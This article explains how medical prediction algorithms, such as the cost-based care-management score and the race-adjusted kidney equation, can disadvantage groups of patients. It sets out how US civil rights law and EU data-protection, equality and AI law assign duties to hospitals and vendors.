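# Anti-Discrimination Law and Data Protection as Limits on Medical Prediction Algorithms: the US Civil Rights Act and the EU GDPR

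## How a medical prediction can disadvantage a group, and which laws bind whom

A medical prediction model is a formula or a trained computer program that turns data about a patient into a score, a class or a recommendation. Hospitals use these models to identify patients likely to become seriously ill, insurers to decide which treatments to approve, and public agencies to allocate services such as home care. Sometimes one group of patients receives less help because of a model than another group with the same medical need, even if nobody who built or bought the model intended it.

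In the United States, the main legal limit on medical predictions that disadvantage a group is civil rights law, above all Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform. In the European Union, the central law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Separate EU equality directives forbid discrimination, and the AI Act regulates AI systems as products.

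US civil rights law is concerned with how a health programme treats people of different races, sexes, ages and so on, while the GDPR is concerned with whether an organisation may use a person's data for a given purpose. A hospital can therefore satisfy one and break the other. It might have every permission it needs to use its patients' records but run a score that disadvantages Black patients, or it might run a score that works the same for everyone but uses records it had no right to use.

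### How a prediction becomes a decision

Suppose a hospital can afford extra nursing support for three in every hundred of its patients. To find them, a developer builds a program from the records of many thousands of past patients. The inputs are facts the hospital had on record at the time, namely age, diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills. The label is the later outcome the program has to predict, for instance whether the patient went into hospital within the next year. The developer trains the program by adjusting it until its output comes as close as possible to the label across those patients. For a current patient, whose outcome is not yet known, the program calculates a score from the inputs alone. The hospital sets a threshold, the score above which it will offer the support. Software may then enrol everyone above the threshold, or a doctor may look at the score and decide for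 herself.

A prediction can disadvantage a group at any of these steps. Some inputs are wrong more often for some patients than for others. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the example of pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, in the preamble to its 2024 rule on discrimination in health care. In one study HHS cites, the devices overestimated oxygen levels more often in patients from minority groups, and doctors were slower to recognise that Black patients with COVID-19 needed treatment. A model that uses oximeter readings carries the same error into its score. A small difference in average scores between two groups can also become a large difference in enrolment when the threshold is near the top of the range.

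The label is often the weakest point, because developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want to predict. Databases don't record need for care, for example, so developers use a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, such as cost. Inputs can also be proxies. Where people of different ethnic backgrounds live in different districts, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, so deleting the ethnicity column removes much less information than one might expect. HHS warns in the same preamble that such correlations can lead to discrimination based on a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination.

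### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment, but places are scarce because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model, but these researchers had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later health records, so they could measure the racial bias and trace its cause.

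The records came from one large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The main sample was 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white with no other race or ethnicity. All were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The model's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medication and detailed costs, all taken from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer had deliberately left race out. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

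The hospital's system automatically put patients forward for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and that the difference in diabetes severity implied a 30% difference.

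By the developer's own yardstick, though, the model worked well. A model is calibrated across groups if a given score means the same actual outcome in each of them. With *R* for the score, *Y* for the outcome and E for the average, the condition is:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

If *Y* is next year's cost, the equation nearly holds. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If *Y* is the number of chronic illnesses, the equation fails. The results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that forecast cost accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

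The study measured this spending gap but did not test what caused it, and the researchers drew on earlier work to explain it. Insured patients can still miss care because they lack transport to the clinic, time off work or childcare. Relations between patients and doctors also play a part. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care on offer. Spending at the hospital is consistent with poorer access, since Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

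The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the score kept out. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital enrolled patients on that basis, so the figure measures the bias in the score rather than an observed change in enrollment.

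Enrolment in the programme depended on doctors' judgement and administrative rules as well as the score. Black patients were over-represented among those enrolled, at 19.2% compared with 11.9% of the whole sample, so the disadvantage appears only when the comparison accounts for illness. The doctors' judgement did little to reduce it. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and chance could easily explain the difference from the actual 19.2%.

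The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race and changing only the label. For the patients each model ranked in the top 3%, the table gives their share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions, and the proportion who were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
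| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost was somewhat less accurate for cost and somewhat more accurate for illness, and it nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. All three labels were defensible measures of who would benefit from the programme, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed the problem.

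The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the model's label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. In this test on stored data, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer planned to build the change into later versions, but the study did not track enrolment afterwards.

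The study's patient records are more than a decade old, it concerned one product, and its detailed results come from one hospital and compare only Black and white patients. Its numbers therefore cannot be applied to models now on sale. The same mechanism can still produce bias in those models, because cost, past use of services and recorded diagnoses remain convenient labels, and all of them depend on who managed to get care. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, a later paper, also identifies training data as a possible source of bias. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes biased algorithms that lead to differences in diagnosis and care, often without their users' knowledge.

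### The laws in outline

The case is legally awkward because the developer had left race out of the inputs and nothing in the study suggests that anyone meant to harm Black patients. It is also awkward because one company chose the label and another organisation set the thresholds. Five sets of rules are relevant to this kind of model.

**Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964** forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal financial assistance, including those run by hospitals, schools and transport agencies. In July 2026 HHS removed liability for unintended unequal effects from its Title VI regulations, but it still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination.

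**Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act** applies the same idea to health care and covers more grounds, which it takes from four older statutes: race, colour and national origin from Title VI, sex from Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972, age from the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, and disability from section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. The detailed regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), includes a provision on patient care decision support tools, its term for any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. In June, HHS (2026) notified health bodies that a federal court had struck down the 2024 rule's gender-identity provisions but that the core protections remain in effect.

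**The GDPR** has applied throughout the EU since May 2018. It governs almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including training a model on patient records and calculating a patient's score. The organisation needs a legal ground for each use, must tell people about it, and may collect no more than the purpose requires. Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health data. The GDPR requires fair processing, but it does not define discrimination or provide a test for comparing outcomes between groups.

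**The EU equality directives** contain those definitions but only partly cover health care. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin and expressly includes health care. A 2004 directive covers sex in access to goods and services. Another directive from 2000 covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Directives require member states to pass their own laws, so a patient normally relies on the national statute, and many countries protect more grounds than the directives require. A European patient who is treated worse because of age or disability therefore has to look to national law, whereas an American patient can rely on one federal statute.

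**The AI Act** of 2024 is closer to product safety law. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and phase in over several years. Medical software is high-risk if it needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. The Act also lists several high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health services.

### Who is bound in the United States

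According to the eCFR, Section 1557 binds three kinds of covered entity: recipients of federal financial assistance, HHS itself, and bodies set up under Title I of the Affordable Care Act, chiefly the exchanges where people buy insurance. Recipients, such as hospitals that take federal health funding, are by far the largest group. If an organisation is principally engaged in health care or health insurance, the duty covers all its operations, not only the department that the federal money pays for.

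Assistance can be a grant, a loan, a subsidy, the services of federal staff or a building let below market rent. It does not include procurement contracts, so a company that sells software to a federal agency at the market price does not become a recipient through that sale. HHS does count money that reaches a body through another recipient, but a patient who benefits from the funds is not a recipient.

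*The Scope of ACA Section 1557* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, mentions litigation over whether this definition covers employers' group health plans, insurers and the administrators who process claims for a plan. The 2024 rule settles part of the question by covering health insurers in full and excluding employers when it comes to their own staff's health benefits.

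A software vendor is liable under Section 1557 only if it receives federal assistance itself, directly or through someone else. Selling a licence to a hospital does not normally meet that test, but running part of the hospital's programme might. McDermott's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of an insurer that hires a broker to carry out its health programme's responsibilities and pays the broker out of federal assistance. The broker then falls under Section 1557 too. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor whose own nurses telephone the patients its model has selected, if federal assistance pays for the work.

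Hospitals and doctors disliked being responsible for products they had not designed. When HHS consulted on the rule, many commenters argued that clinicians may lack the information to notice a discriminatory algorithm and that developers should share the liability. One wanted strict liability for manufacturers instead of users. Another wanted a safe harbour for anyone who used a tool as its maker intended. HHS adopted none of these proposals. In the rule's preamble on govinfo, it answered that each covered entity "is independently required to comply", that a provider's liability does not depend on the developer's, and that covered entities must exercise due diligence when they acquire tools. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, an advocacy group's comment, welcomed the refusal of a safe harbour, arguing that one would have led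 parties to blame each other whenever a tool did harm.

A hospital therefore cannot transfer its duty to a vendor by contract. To apply for the funding, it must give HHS its own assurance of compliance, and a clause in a software licence does not alter that promise. Such a clause can at most oblige the vendor to reimburse the hospital. The commenters' complaint still has some merit, because whoever picks the label often has no duty under Section 1557, and the hospital that does have one may never learn what the label was.

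### Who is bound in the European Union

The European rules apply to organisations based on what they do, regardless of whether they receive public funding. One company can have different roles under different laws for the same product.

Under the GDPR, the controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that decides to score its patients is the controller, and a company that calculates the scores for it is a processor. The controller has most of the duties, including finding a legal ground, informing patients and answering their requests. The processor must keep the data secure, follow the controller's documented instructions and work under a written contract whose main terms the GDPR prescribes. If the processor starts to use the hospital's records for its own purposes, it becomes a controller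 for that use and needs its own legal ground.

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check the training data for bias, write the technical documentation and supply instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it places its system on the EU market. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider.

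The equality directives do not use these categories. National laws based on them apply to both public and private bodies, and in health care they most naturally apply to whoever provides or refuses the care.

### One risk score in Ohio and Lyon

A hypothetical company in Massachusetts sells a care-management score trained to predict each patient's costs for the next year. Its two customers are a non-profit hospital in Ohio that takes federal health funding and a public hospital in Lyon. Both hospitals send patient records to the company's servers, receive scores and offer a nurse-led programme to the highest-scoring patients.

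In Ohio the hospital is a covered entity. It owes its patients a programme free of discrimination on all the Section 1557 grounds, and it owes HHS reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination in its decision support tools. The company receives an ordinary commercial fee, so it is probably not a covered entity and owes the patients nothing under Section 1557. Its obligations to the hospital come from their contract. A careful hospital would use that contract to require the name of the label, the list of inputs, results by race and sex, and notice of any change, because the civil rights rules do not make the company provide them. If the company also ran the nursing programme with federal money, it would probably owe the patients the same duty as the hospital.

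In Lyon, the hospital is the controller under the GDPR. It must have a legal ground for scoring its patients and must tell them it does so. The company is the hospital's processor, so it must keep the records secure and confidential and follow the hospital's instructions. Because the servers are in the United States, transferring the records there also needs a legal basis. If the software ran entirely on the hospital's own computers and the company had no access to the records, the company would not be a processor. If the company kept copies of the records to train its next product, it would be a controller for that purpose and directly answerable to the patients.

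Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, wherever the servers are. A score that helps a public hospital decide who gets a health service is probably high-risk, although that depends on what the company sells it for. If it is high-risk, the company owes duties to European regulators that are not comparable to any it has under Section 1557.

A patient in Lyon who believes the programme passes over people of her ethnic origin can also bring a claim under the French statute of 27 May 2008, which implements the EU equality directives. Her claim would be mainly against the hospital, as it would be in Ohio.

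The legal effect would also differ if the two hospitals applied the remedy from the 2019 study and retrained the model on illness instead of cost. In Ohio, retraining would not change anyone's legal role. In Lyon, it could well count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, and the hospital would then take over the provider's duties for the retrained model.

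## Using race, sex or age as an input to a medical model

The developer of the care-management score left race out of the inputs. Many other medical formulas include race, sex or age, so two patients with identical test results can get different scores. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The EU counterpart, direct discrimination, means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of such a characteristic.

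Banning race, sex and age as inputs would make medicine worse. A heart-risk score that ignored age would be nearly useless, and many laboratories have separate normal ranges for men and women. Race is harder to defend as an input, and its effect varies between tools. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a survey of these tools by the health policy organisation KFF, includes a heart-risk calculator that gave Black patients a higher risk than otherwise similar patients, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. The usual kidney formula made Black patients look healthier, which could delay their treatment. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

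### One patient's kidney function under two equations

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Laboratories use the level of creatinine in the blood to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute. A healthy young adult has an eGFR of around 100. In the United States, an adult on the kidney transplant list builds up waiting time from the day their eGFR is 20 or lower, or from the first day of regular dialysis if that comes sooner. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who is offered a kidney.

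A research group called CKD-EPI published the standard US equation in 2009 and a replacement in 2021. For a man whose creatinine (*Scr*, in milligrams per decilitre) is above 0.9, they are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (*Scr*/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (*Scr*/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Both equations have further terms for women and for lower creatinine levels. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the 2009 equation has a creatinine term of 0.1936 and an age term of 0.6795, so his score is 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6795 = 18.5. If the laboratory records him as Black, it multiplies that score by 1.159 and reports 21.5.

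| Equation | Recorded as Black | Recorded as not Black |
|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

Under the 2009 kidney function equation, which included race, a non-Black man would have qualified for transplant waiting time at a creatinine of 3.29 mg/dL, while a Black man of the same age would have had to wait until his reached about 3.72. If their scores before the race adjustment fell by three points a year, the Black man would have qualified about eleven months later.

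### Why kidney specialists dropped the race term

The race term came from studies that measured filtration directly, by injecting a tracer and timing how fast it cleared. Black participants filtered more on average than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle and therefore produce more creatinine, but the evidence for that was weak. The formula also allowed only two answers, Black or not Black, which did not fit a patient with one Black parent and ignored the genetic variety among Black people.

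In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. The task force recommended a race-neutral equation, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* recounts.

Simply deleting the multiplier would have created a new error. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C-Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the options with directly measured filtration. The table shows the median error of each option in millilitres per minute.

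| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2021 equation therefore spreads the error over everyone. Whether an error harms a patient depends on how the doctor uses the estimate. An estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or cut the dose. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-neutral estimates more accurate and narrowed the gap between the groups, so there was an alternative to both using race and accepting a worse test.

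### The waiting-time credit

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the national transplant waiting list. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit company, has long run the list under a federal contract. In July 2022 OPTN barred hospitals from submitting race-adjusted scores. The change helped new candidates but did not help Black patients who had already lost waiting time.

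The network's board therefore voted unanimously on 5 December 2022 to restore the lost waiting time. Under UNOS's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, every kidney transplant programme had until 3 January 2024 to search its list for affected Black candidates, notify all its candidates and apply for the restored time. Each application needed a laboratory record showing that the patient's score had been above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. According to a guidance page from HRSA, a federal health agency, titled *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, the network offered hospitals a data file of the Black candidates on their lists to help with the search.

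Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results in national data on more than 181,000 adults. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that over 21,000 candidates received credit between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The rise was short-term, and since the study was not a randomised trial, something else may account for part of it. According to HCPLive (2026), the researchers found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for candidates who were not Black. Because kidneys are scarce, some candidates must have moved down the list, but the loss was spread across too many people to be detected.

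Many eligible patients received no credit, often because of missing records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covered 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 received credit, and the necessary laboratory records were unavailable for 104. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, reported that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide received a credit in the first year, though that figure includes candidates the race term had never affected.

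### The lawsuits over the race term

Patients had filed at least ten lawsuits against UNOS by October 2024, according to a Reuters count repeated in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024). A federal court in Tennessee issued the fullest ruling in February 2025, in the case of Dexter Welch, a Black patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

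Welch began dialysis in April 2018, and the hospital counted his waiting time from then. In late 2023 it found a blood test from September 2011 that gave a score of 23 with the race term and 19 without. (The multiplier here was about 1.21, as in an older equation, rather than 1.159.) He received a credit of 2,417 days, more than six and a half years. By then the hospital had listed him as inactive because of poor health, and he could no longer receive a kidney.

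Welch sued both UNOS and the hospital under Title VI. In *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (FindLaw), the judge rejected the claim against UNOS because federal payments under a contract for services are not financial assistance. The hospital, which did receive assistance, argued that the race term had been the national standard of care and that it had followed the same listing process for everyone. The judge replied that the hospital had raised Welch's score solely because of his race, and left it to a jury to decide whether this was intentional discrimination.

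Some of the most damaging evidence came from the hospital's emails. When the hospital dropped the race term from laboratory reports in July 2020, a senior executive described the change as part of removing "sources of racism". Staff then drafted a notice to patients about their changed scores and deliberately left out race. The hospital's delay in correcting Welch's waiting time also counted against it with the judge. On this reasoning, a hospital can face legal trouble for failing to repair the harm promptly as well as for using the formula.

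Other courts have let cases go forward. In March 2024, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a Title VI claim by Anthony Randall, a former transplant candidate, according to the case-law database Midpage (2024). In February 2026, a judge there was still considering whether a suit against UNOS and Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, could proceed as a class action, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). That same month, a Georgia judge allowed a Black veteran's Title VI claim against UNOS to continue, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS has argued in one of the proposed class actions that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores.

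These are mostly early rulings. They establish that a race term in a medical formula can support a claim of intentional discrimination, but not that using such a term is always intentional discrimination.

### Race-neutral lung tests

Lung specialists faced a similar problem on a larger scale. In spirometry, a patient blows into a tube and a computer compares the volume of air with the volume it predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The widely used 2012 equations also used race, and generally predicted lower volumes for Black people. Suppose, in round figures, that the equations predict 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.5 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If each blows 3.0 litres, the white man reaches 75% of his predicted volume and the Black man 86%, so the Black man is less likely to get a diagnosis.

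The American Thoracic Society has urged doctors to replace race-based lung tests, according to the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY. Race-neutral equations have been available since 2022. In *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Assessment*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) applied the old and new equations to data on 369,077 people and projected the effect of switching across the US population. Diagnoses of one broad type of impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air but the airways are not blocked, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

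The equations with and without the race term predicted symptoms, later disease and death about equally well, which undermines the main argument for the term, that it improves accuracy. A lower score can help a patient get treatment or compensation, but it can also lead to a firefighter losing her job or a surgeon deciding that an operation is too risky. The projections also assume that everyone keeps using the same cut-offs, which doctors could change.

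### When US law permits such an input

Title VI allows private individuals to sue only for intentional discrimination. If a rule doesn't mention race, they must show that the decision-maker chose it at least partly because it would harm a group, not just knowing that it would. A formula that multiplies its result by 1.159 for Black patients openly classifies people by race, so courts don't ordinarily require proof of hostility. The Tennessee judge nevertheless discussed the stricter test for intent, and relied partly on what the hospital knew and failed to do.

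An explicit racial classification must normally pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law. The institution must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court applied this test to university admissions and ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private but takes federal money, and the majority treated Title VI as imposing the constitutional standard on it.

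Parts of that ruling could cause problems for medical models that use race. The Court held that race may never count against an applicant and that, when places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for the rest. Outside university admissions, it named only two interests that its past decisions had accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. Clinical accuracy was not one of them, though the case gave the Court no reason to consider it.

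Justice Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, arguing that Title VI is worded differently from the Constitution and shouldn't be read to mean the same thing. On his reading, Title VI has no exception for compelling interests, so a hospital could not defend a racial classification by giving a good reason for it. The Tennessee court cited his opinion when it rejected Welch's own request for judgment, because Welch had argued from the constitutional test.

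The rules on age are much looser than those on race. The Age Discrimination Act, from which Section 1557 takes its ban on age discrimination, permits a programme to take age into account where this is necessary to its normal operation. In the preamble to its 2024 rule, HHS described race as a highly suspect input and age as more likely to have a clinical purpose supported by evidence. The rules on sex fall in between. Hospitals must look for sex as an input in their decision support tools, as they must for race and age, but a physical difference between men and women can justify its use. In constitutional cases, a public body needs an "exceedingly persuasive" reason to treat the sexes differently, which is a less demanding standard than strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Skrmetti (2025) that a medical rule does not require such a reason merely because it mentions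 sex.

### Direct discrimination in the European Union

Directive 2000/43, the Race Equality Directive, has no general defence for direct discrimination. A hospital that treats a patient less favourably because of ethnic origin cannot escape liability by proving that its reasons were good or its statistics sound. The directive makes an exception for certain jobs, which doesn't apply to medical care, and it permits member states to adopt positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. The claimant need not prove a hostile motive. Most of the argument is therefore about whether two patients were in a comparable situation and whether one was worse off.

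Under the preamble to Directive 2004/113, differences in health care that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, because the situations are not comparable. The directive also permits services exclusively or primarily for one sex if they serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The directive originally let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged that exception. In March 2011, in case C-236/09, the EU Court of Justice ruled the exception invalid from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. A health insurer therefore cannot use a patient's sex to set her premium, even if the statistics are accurate, although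 a hospital can use it to interpret her blood test.

### Three formulas under both systems

The 2009 kidney equation is the clearest case of a race term that delays care. It classifies patients by race, and in the United States a hospital would struggle to show that it still needed this equation after the 2021 equation appeared. Past use is harder to judge because hospitals were following national guidance, and that is roughly what the Tennessee jury would have to weigh. In the EU, the Black patient in the worked example has the same blood result as a white patient but gets a later place in the queue. A hospital could argue that the two patients were not comparable because their true kidney function differed on average. A court would probably reject that argument, because it uses ethnic origin as evidence for treating people differently because of ethnic origin.

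Including race in a model can make it more accurate for a minority group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. A family history of cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants, probably because it was less reliably recorded. A model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved their predictions and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

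This is the best medical argument for a race term, but US law is unfavorable to it. The classification is as explicit as the one in the kidney equation, and a court might ask why the hospital didn't take better family histories. A white patient would find it hard to show any injury if screening is available to everyone who wants it, but he might have a case if places are limited. The nearest precedent concerns New York's pandemic guidance, which told doctors to treat being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor when COVID-19 drugs were scarce. Two residents sued, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2022 because neither had been ill and gone without the drugs. The court did not decide whether the guidance was lawful.

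EU law is no clearer. The hospital could argue that patients with different risks are not comparable, but the Race Equality Directive has no equivalent of the passage on physical differences between the sexes. National positive action rules, where they exist, might provide a safer basis.

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Healthy men have more of it in their blood than healthy women. One widely used test therefore sets the upper limit of normal at 34 nanograms per litre for men and 16 for women, instead of a shared limit of 26. The separate limits flag a woman with a level of 20 but not a man with a level of 30. The shared limit would flag the man but not the woman.

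That man could complain that he would have been flagged if he were a woman. The hospital can answer that 30 is within the normal range for men, and it has good grounds for this answer in both legal systems. In the EU, the preamble to Directive 2004/113 covers the case almost exactly. In the United States, the hospital can point out that the thresholds reflect a measured physical difference and that each is set at the same point in the healthy range for that sex.

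The medical benefit is less certain than the legal position. Lee, Ferry and colleagues followed 48,282 patients in Scotland for *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2019). A more sensitive test with separate thresholds for women and men identified 42% more women and 6% more men with heart damage. But women with heart damage were still less likely than men to receive treatment, and their rate of later heart attacks and cardiac deaths hardly changed.

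### Is it discrimination to repair a model with race in view?

Removing a race term is usually the easy case. A harder one is a model like the care-management score, which never used race but put Black patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a hospital discovers this, compares several replacement models, and picks one partly because it enrols more Black patients. There is a serious argument that the repair is itself disparate treatment:

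1. Title VI forbids a hospital that takes federal money to deny someone a benefit because of race.
2. A denial is because of race if it would not have happened but for race.
3. The hospital would have kept the old model if the patients it overlooked had not been disproportionately Black.
4. The number of places is fixed, so some white patients whom the old model would have enrolled now miss out.
5. Those patients therefore lost their places because of race.
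6. A racial decision of this kind must pass strict scrutiny, and reducing a general disparity is not a compelling interest.

The Tennessee ruling supports the second premise, since it applied the but-for test to Title VI. The fourth is plainly true of the care-management programme. The best authority for the third and fifth is Ricci v. DeStefano, a 2009 Supreme Court employment case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. HHS has now removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, so a hospital would find the same defence harder to use.

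The usual reply is that the fifth premise doesn't follow from the third. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) argues that a developer can pay attention to race while building a model without treating any individual differently because of race. Developers always choose among many possible labels, datasets and inputs, and nobody is entitled to benefit from a flawed choice. She distinguishes correcting a bias from preferring one group, and argues that only some techniques, such as a lower cut-off for one race, need the special legal justification required for affirmative action. She reads Ricci narrowly. The firefighters in that case had studied for and taken a particular exam before the city discarded their results, whereas a patient has not acted in reliance on a particular risk score.

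If a white patient misses a place under the retrained care-management model, changing only the race on his record would not change his score, because race is not an input. He missed the place because he was less ill than the patients who got one. The same change would alter his score under the 2009 kidney equation, which does use race.

Hellman (2020) goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that the law does not forbid every use of race inside an algorithm and that race may sometimes help to decide which other facts are relevant. She points out that the police can include race in a suspect's description without courts treating this as a racial classification. Her argument would support the cancer model that gives less weight to family history for Black patients. Relying on it is much riskier, however, because such a model fails the test above and she was writing three years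 before the Harvard decision.

Kim's position is stronger, at least for a change of label. In 2023 two federal appeals courts accepted similar reasoning when they upheld admissions policies for selective public schools in Virginia and Boston. The policies did not use any applicant's race, although officials had hoped to make the schools more diverse. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024. But both appeals courts relied partly on the fact that the groups who sued were still doing well under the new policies, and other courts need not follow their decisions.

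The credit for lost waiting time is more open to legal challenge, because only Black candidates can receive it. Its defenders can cite the first interest on the Supreme Court's list, remedying specific, identified discrimination. Each credit depends on one patient's laboratory record and restores only the days that patient lost because of the race term. A white candidate cannot have lost any time this way. The network could have offered the credit to anyone whose score included the multiplier, without mentioning race, and the same people would have qualified. However, this defense requires the original discrimination to have been unlawful, and no court had decided that it was when the network adopted the policy.

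The current administration opposes much of this. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the parts of its Title VI regulations that prohibited unintended discriminatory effects. It also deleted a clause that had allowed funded programmes to take affirmative action even without past discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In guidance from July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi had already warned against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria that an institution chooses because they correlate with race or in order to advantage a racial group. Pillsbury sees some tension between the two documents, since the guidance encourages institutions to examine the racial effects of neutral criteria, while under the rule such effects alone are not a violation.

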